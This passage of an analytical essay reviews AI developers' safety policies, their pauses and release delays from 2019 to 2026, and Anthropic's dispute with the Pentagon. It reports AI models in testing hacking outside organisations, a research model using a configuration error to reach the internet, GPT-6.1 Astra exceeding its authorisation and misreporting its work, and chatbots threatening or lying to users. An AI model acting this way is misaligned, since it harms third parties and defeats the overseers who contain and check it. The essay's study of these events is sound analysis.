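| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | Nothing specific, but it "would strongly consider" a pause |

Pausing would hurt Anthropic most in the last situation, which is also the most likely because several developers are so close together. The promise is strongest when Anthropic has a comfortable lead, which is when race models predict that a company would be more careful anyway.

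The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Under the July revision, acceleration counts only if the overall pace roughly doubles. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI's help kept it at the old pace, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, even though half the progress would depend on AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace would not indicate. But the definition allows AI to take over much of the research before any promise to delay applies.

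### Why Anthropic changed it, and whether it broke its word

Anthropic's main argument is that a company pausing alone would let careless rivals set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) adds some practical difficulties. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. And RAND, an American research institute, says the highest security standard it describes is "currently not possible", so a company that promised to wait for it might wait indefinitely.

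The point about security is persuasive, but the ambiguous tests are a weaker reason. They explain why Anthropic could not convince other companies and governments to act, but not why it should stop binding itself. In 2023 it treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to set off the alarm early.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member preferred the new flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind when he heard the Sirens, and a binding safety commitment similarly guards against a company changing its mind under pressure.

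Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard every developer's safety promises as worthless. Anthropic can defend the change on procedural grounds, because the policy had always allowed the board to amend it after consulting the trust. Its defence is weaker on substance, because the first version of the policy led readers to expect mostly small updates, and competition from other American companies was not the emergency that version had described.

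Anthropic deserves some credit for retreating openly, since it could have kept the promise in name by defining the next level so loosely that it would never have to pause. It also introduced new checks. It must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and since April 2026 the trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. These checks make a reckless decision easier to see but do not give the reviewers power to stop it.

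Anthropic says that it met the level 3 standard at reasonable cost, and that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it kept the promise while the burden was manageable and withdrew it when it expected the burden to grow. An owner interested only in profit would do this, and so would one who sincerely believed that its rivals were more dangerous.

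### What the other developers' policies allow

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that this happened before governments had replaced the voluntary system with anything durable.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change. The clause was still there in June 2026, when the institute finished collecting evidence. Another clause lets OpenAI's leadership overrule its internal safety advisers. Even then, the nonprofit's safety committee could halt a release, because its power does not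 come from this policy.

OpenAI's clause is arguably stricter than Anthropic's new text, because OpenAI's safeguards apply unless a rival's behaviour gives it a reason to relax them. Most of Anthropic's promises to delay apply only once it has evidence about its rivals. Without that evidence, Anthropic promises little more than to consider a delay.

Google DeepMind has said since February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its safety policy may depend on other developers adopting similar ones. One reviewer concludes that the company has in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the policy. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. A reviewer says that Meta has also backslid on pausing, and Meta's policy gives its board no power over release decisions.

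The reviewers have a more basic complaint about xAI. Its policy sets risk thresholds, but it has no procedure for deciding about release when one is crossed, and it gives no one defined authority to make that decision. The reviewers call the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

Rules that depend on what competitors do can weaken safety even if every company follows them. Suppose a hypothetical rule lets each of five companies release a model up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. If they release in turn and each uses its full allowance, the fifth model will be 61% riskier than the riskiest model available at the start.

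Companies have also dropped promises to refuse certain customers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### How specific the promises are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies before Anthropic rewrote its own. It used 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and responds to risks, and who is responsible. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%.

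The scores are low partly because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers, so it would be harsh to blame companies for vague thresholds. But a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to write down who can veto a release. Few do so, perhaps because executives would have to give up some control.

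The wording on pauses is similarly weak. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like stopping development, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has broken its promise. Most also do not make clear who has the final say.

These policies matter more now that governments have begun to give them legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published policy, though Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is unclear. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, so the fine alone would not persuade it to delay a major release. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague rule is harder to violate.

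A policy's score does not show whether the company follows it. The best-known attempt to measure compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on their public disclosures about eight commitments made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, though some companies may have had good security without disclosing it. None of the commitments required a company to pause, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that a company had held its systems back.

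### Computing power spent on safety

Companies reveal little about their spending on safety, which is harder to fake than a policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July went to safety work. The draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September calls safety work "resource-intensive" but does not give its cost.

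The 6% figure covers one week, and Anthropic decided which week to sample and what counted as safety. The figure also excludes the computing used to serve customers, so safety's share of the company's total capacity must be smaller. But some safety research needs skilled people more than chips, so a share of computing understates it.

The nearest comparison is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the control of very powerful AI. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received anything close to that amount. This is a clearer failure than Anthropic's rewrite, because OpenAI had named a quantity and a period. Anthropic has published a low figure but never promised a higher one, so the two numbers do not show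 which company cares more about safety.

### Do mission-controlled companies score better?

The July 2026 index allows a rough comparison by type of owner. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, but the graders were outside experts. The table leaves out Z.ai of China (0.88) and Mistral of France (0.33), which are not part of the ownership comparison. The index did not grade Microsoft.

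| Developer | Type of control | Overall grade | Grade for safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission and founder | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | Mission | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Founder | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Founder | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Investor, with strong managers | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Founder | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | Founder | F (0.47) | F |

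The two mission-controlled companies average 2.47, and the four purely founder-controlled companies average 1.11. The mission-controlled companies have the two highest scores of the seven, which would happen by chance 1 time in 21 if control were unrelated to the scores.

The scores are weaker evidence for the effect of a trust or a nonprofit than they seem, because OpenAI and Anthropic are not independent cases. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Both companies are American, began with a stated concern about dangerous AI, and hired many of the researchers who shared it. Any of these facts could explain their scores even if the trust and the nonprofit had no effect. The founder-controlled companies also differ more from each other than the two groups' averages do. Google DeepMind scored 1.54 points above DeepSeek, and Google is older, far larger, and subject to different laws. A dozen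 companies, or seven, are too few to separate the effects of so many differences.

Part of the pattern comes from the index itself, because one indicator measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and mission-controlled companies earn credit for that. Recalculating the scores from the published letter grades without the governance and information-sharing areas leaves the top three in the same order, at about 2.25, 1.98 and 1.83, but OpenAI is then only slightly ahead of Google DeepMind.

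The index also rewards disclosure. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire took the top five of the nine places. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice and has to assume that official reports are true. A secretive company that delayed a dangerous model for six months might get no credit, while one that published a long report and released the model on schedule could score well.

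Anthropic received an overall grade of C+ both before and after it rewrote its safety policy to drop the unconditional pause. Reviewers criticised the change and urged the company to reverse it, but its safety policy still received the highest grade of any company's.

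## Decisions on training and release, 2019 to 2026

A company's past decisions are the nearest thing to a test of whether it will follow its safety policy. Since 2019 frontier developers have disclosed about a dozen decisions to stop, delay or limit a system, mostly because it might be dangerous. Like a doctor's case reports, these show that a developer can hold a system back, but there is no control group, and nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

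### GPT-2 and the first Claude

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text for several plausible paragraphs, but published only the smallest version. The announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), cited the risk of fake news, spam and impersonation. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

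No incident came before this decision, and no government had asked for it. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time and had no product to sell, so waiting nearly nine months cost it hardly any revenue. The delay also withheld less than it seemed to, because by August two young computer scientists had trained their own copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Some researchers complained that OpenAI had made an ordinary advance look frightening to get attention.

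Holding back the first Claude was more expensive. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic says that it trained the model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research because it did not want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Roose reports in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (The New York Times, 2023) that OpenAI hurried partly because it worried that rivals would release a chatbot first. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

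ChatGPT was widely known by then, so Anthropic may have lost the strongest position in the consumer market by waiting. The loss may also have been much smaller, since a young company with few chips could not have served 100 million people. The founders made this decision before the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose any directors, so the trust was not responsible for it.

### Mythos Preview and the suspension of Fable 5

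In the spring of 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, arguing that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). In June it put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model, with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing its hacking abilities. Anthropic therefore held back general access for a few months at most, without any known incident, and has not said what the delay cost.

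Less than a week after the launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from every customer because of a US government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everybody. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

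Officials acted after they learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, Amazon had reportedly told the administration about the technique. If this is true, Amazon, a large shareholder with almost no votes, helped take the model off the market, although its motive is unknown.

Anthropic objected strongly, calling the flaw narrow, saying users could get similar results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warning that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Two weeks later the department let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as Fortune (2026) reported. The US lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's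 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes what followed as a fragile truce.

The suspension lasted 19 days, and it does not count as restraint, because Anthropic could not lawfully have gone ahead. *Suspending Fable 5 access*, which relays reporting by Axios, adds that the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the release back and had failed to persuade it. If the claim is true, the episode may even be evidence of a lack of restraint. It deserves some caution, because it reached the public second-hand from an administration in open conflict with the company.

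### OpenAI's two training pauses

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that models being tested had broken into outside organisations' systems, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports. Most of the year's other decisions followed one of these disclosures.

OpenAI stopped work first. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called the company's incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI gave the details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it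 had also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completed tasks, on the latest models it meant to release.

OpenAI gave a second reason for the pause besides the incident. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began giving Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, less than four weeks after reaching its conclusion about the model's hacking ability.

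OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays", but the only figure it gives is for the new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it checks. Over a year, that equals the computing used in 73 days of the monitored work. For this part of its research, the permanent monitoring therefore probably takes up more computing than OpenAI lost in the two-week pause. A permanent overhead is easier to overlook than a pause, but it may be better evidence that a company is giving up resources for safety.

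The pause did not follow from a published rule. OpenAI said it needed an approach beyond its safety policy, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting that policy at the time. It is unclear whether the nonprofit's safety committee took part in the decision.

OpenAI began its second pause on 20 September, suspending training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, "11 days" later in the company's words, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. It then cut training off from the internet.

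OpenAI told the public about the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had disclosed further weaknesses in its internal systems, found in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders therefore had only the company's word that the reason for the pause no longer applied.

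OpenAI kept selling finished models throughout the September pause, so customers would hardly have noticed it. The company lists two product launches during those 11 days: GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. It advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI did lose research time, and possibly up to 11 days relative to rivals that kept training.

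### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its flagship. Internal tests had found problems with safety, alignment and the way the model handled tasks without authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a better flagship, depending on the October date OpenAI had intended. The company published a safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on launch day.

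This is a clearer case than the training pauses in one way, because OpenAI gave up something it was about to sell. But it is hard to say how much of the decision was restraint. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. A model that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product. A bank, for example, would not pay much for an assistant that edits accounts without being asked. OpenAI therefore had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to wait, so the decision is little evidence of what it would do if the two conflicted.

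### Anthropic's summer halt and its six-week delay

After its staff reviewed 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. In August it halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, called such steps a good start but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

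The six-week delay Amodei announced on 30 November differs because he did not link it to any incident. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

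Anthropic is using the time for expensive work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional technical employees, some of them senior team leaders, to safety and security projects, and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

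Existing models stay on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*), so the cost depends on how late the next one arrives. If that model would raise revenue by 30%, as in the earlier example, launching it six weeks late would forgo about $2.3 billion at the third-quarter rate. That is under 0.2% of the company's market value by then, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts at roughly $1.3 trillion. Purely selfish shareholders should accept the delay if they think it lowers the chance of losing everything by 0.2 percentage points. The cost could be higher if a rival used the six weeks to take the lead permanently, or close to zero if staff make up the time later.

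The essay mentions two other delays, which some news reports confused with this one. Anthropic had recently put off the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect harmful requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly", but nobody outside the company can check how much revenue it lost. The passage doesn't name the models or give dates, and Anthropic did launch a new flagship, Fable 5.2, on 9 November.

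### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Meta had disclosed in early August that Muse had hacked another company during a test, so the delay probably belongs with the decisions that followed incidents. Zuckerberg mentioned it while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown. The delay helps his argument because it suggests that companies can be trusted to stop by themselves. Amodei likewise described Anthropic's delays in an essay where he argued for legislation, so it would be unfair to hold this against Meta alone.

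Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted who could use it, according to Business Today. Twelve days earlier, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google had disclosed that Gemini hacked into three companies in May. The timing makes caution a plausible motive, but companies often try out an expensive new model on a few customers first. Google did not hold back the rest of the product line for long. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three more Gemini 4 models launched between 10 and 18 November, one of them with a free tier.

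### Reported cases of haste

Rivals' launches appear in the record more often as a reason to hurry than as a reason to wait. Before ChatGPT appeared, Google had kept its chatbot technology away from most of the public. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because its reputation was at stake, according to CNBC. Google had franchise value to protect, since a search engine that invents facts may lose its users. But the caution ended within months, and Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Alba and Love (2023), in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, report that one employee who tested Bard called it a pathological liar, and that a manager overruled a team's finding that it was not ready.

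Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine the day after Google's announcement. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know "that we made them [Google] dance". Ten days later Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024) reports that the company compressed its safety tests into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. A year later, Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, found that some testers had only days to examine new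 models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, which is probably part of the explanation.

xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety document in July 2025, a day after an earlier version had praised Hitler in public posts, and published one about six weeks later. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring roughly three weeks before publishing its first safety document for the model. Late publication stops outsiders from objecting while an objection could still change anything, though it does not prove that a company skipped the tests.

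Meta's best-known case concerns safeguards rather than testing time. Horwitz (2025) reported in The Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg had pressed staff to loosen the limits on Meta's chatbot companions because he did not want to miss another trend after missing Snapchat and TikTok. The companions would then engage in sexual role-play, even with users who said they were children. Meta called the newspaper's tests manipulative and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

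The launches of autumn 2026 are weaker evidence of the same kind. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models between 9 and 18 November, and OpenAI released its model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI also set exactly the same price as Anthropic had for Fable 5.2. The companies were plainly watching each other, but the close dates alone are not enough to show that any of them shortened its tests.

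### Triggers and owners

The table sorts the cases of holding back by what set them off.

| Trigger | Developer and type of control | What it held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own tests or judgement | OpenAI (nonprofit) | Full GPT-2, February to November 2019 | Full release |
| Own tests or judgement | Anthropic (founder, at that time) | First Claude, spring 2022 to March 2023 | Release after ChatGPT |
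| Own tests or judgement | Anthropic (mission and founder) | General access to Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Public version with safeguards in June |
| Own tests or judgement | OpenAI (mission) | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October 2026 | Successor on 17 November |
| Own tests or judgement | Anthropic (mission and founder) | Pretraining of its next model, at least six weeks from November 2026 | Due to start in January |
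| Incident | OpenAI (mission) | Reinforcement learning, two weeks in summer 2026; largest run for longer | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| Incident | Anthropic (mission and founder) | Outside evaluations and riskier training environments, several weeks in August 2026 | Temporary halt |
| Incident | OpenAI (mission) | Training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training restarted |
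| Probably an incident | Meta (founder) | A Muse model, by September 2026 | Unclear |
| Unclear | Google (founder) | Wider access to Gemini 4 Argon, from 30 September 2026 | Other Gemini 4 models on sale in November |
| Government order | Anthropic (mission and founder) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Access restored; not restraint |

Although no case of restraint began with a rival's move, rivals' moves helped to end two of the longest delays, as the race models predict. These were the delays in releasing Anthropic's first Claude and Google's chatbot. OpenAI's two training pauses were short and lasted until the company was satisfied with its repairs, even though its competitors had not stopped.

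The table has eight decisions from 2026, excluding the government's order. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two mission-controlled companies, made six of them, and Meta and Google made one each. xAI, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear. These counts may overstate the effect of mission control, because three of the six decisions followed the companies' own security incidents. A developer that loses control of its models more often has more occasions to pause, so a high count can reflect accidents as well as caution. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish more about their decisions than most of the others.

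Developers have rushed under all three types of control. OpenAI was under a nonprofit's control when it rushed GPT-4o, so the nonprofit's right to appoint the board evidently did not protect the testing schedule.

Companies with different types of owner have, however, held back less central products that could help fraudsters. In 2023 Meta withheld Voicebox, a system that imitates voices, because of the risk of misuse. In 2024 OpenAI limited its Voice Engine to a few partners, and Microsoft's researchers declined to release VASA-1, which turns a photograph into a talking face. None of the three companies depended on these products for much revenue, which suggests that the money lost by waiting matters at least as much as the type of owner.

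### Costly restraint without outside pressure

Amodei claims Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choice in ways that are hard to see.

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude is the best candidate for costly restraint that nobody demanded. The possible loss was enormous, there had been no incident, and the founders could not have known how well ChatGPT would do. That last point also weakens the case, because if they expected to lose little, their decision shows that they would accept a small loss, and the large one was bad luck. The evidence for their motive is Anthropic's own account, published afterwards.

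Anthropic knew that many customers would pay for Mythos Preview, and the government had not yet intervened. Still, the company was earning money from its other models throughout, and it found a way to sell the underlying model within months.

If Amodei is right, the delay of November 2026 involved no incident, but Anthropic was under plenty of outside pressure. Four months earlier, it had disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations. Johnson notes that the announcement came less than a month after midterm elections marked by a backlash against AI, and that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority. Amodei was also asking Congress for a law that would bind his competitors, and a company that has just delayed its own model is in a better position to ask. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion in its share sale eleven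 days before the announcement. A selfish owner in the same position might have done the same, though none of this proves that the motive was selfish.

On the evidence so far, no developer has knowingly given up a large share of its value to hold back a system without pressure from an incident, a government or public outcry. The largest cost that outsiders can estimate is from Anthropic's six-week delay, and it is a fraction of one percent of the company's value. The known pauses were too short to show what an owner would do if safety required a year-long one.

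### Decisions that nobody announced

Some decisions missing from the public record would make the companies look better and others would make them look worse, and nobody knows which kind is more common. OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay, which the public learned only because the committee's chair testified in court. A developer may also drop a dangerous project before anyone outside has heard of it, and doing so could easily show more restraint than a two-week pause. Unflattering decisions also go unreported, since no firm issues a statement when its managers hear a warning and launch on schedule.

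Announced decisions are also hard to interpret, because a limited release can serve other purposes, such as advertising a model's power. After the export order against Anthropic, the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus mocked the company for describing its product "as a munition in every press release", which he regarded as branding. But such descriptions also hurt Anthropic if they helped persuade officials that the model was dangerous enough to ban.

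Developers can also limit a release because chips are scarce. The public record does not rule out that Mythos Preview was too expensive to run for millions of users, whatever Anthropic thought of the danger. Anthropic's later models are better evidence of its motives. According to TecAdmin, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to anyone, but sells Mythos 5.2 mainly to organisations that pass its checks, at the same price. Selling a customer Fable instead of Mythos saves no computing capacity and brings in no more money, so fear of misuse, or of being blamed for it, is the most likely reason for the restriction. Anthropic also loses little revenue this way, because customers who are refused Mythos can still buy Fable.

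## Refusing a powerful customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Most of the decisions above concern when a developer trains or releases a model. A developer can also sell a model and forbid some uses of it. The best-documented example is Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Here the government wanted fewer limits and punished the company for keeping two of them.

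### The two forbidden uses

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

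In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision, an objection that could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse. Holding back a model that works badly does not normally count as restraint, but it does here because the customer wanted the model anyway.

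### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Or he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

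On the afternoon of the 27th, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed the formal designation, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

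### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue is also limited to sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, where it complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

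Lin's order protects a company from being punished for publicly explaining its refusal. It does not entitle Anthropic to keep the Pentagon as a customer on its own terms. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The second law led to the opposite result. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law required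 malicious intent too.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

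No decision on the request is known, so the second designation remains in force as of December 2026. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in work for other customers.

### The government's case

An elected government decides how the country fights its wars, and Congress and the courts decide which methods are lawful. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier that adds its own limits replaces these public decisions with the preferences of a few executives whom voters cannot remove. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful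 military uses.

The practical worry is that a tool might fail or refuse a request when soldiers depend on it, which could cost lives. Michael testified that Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports.

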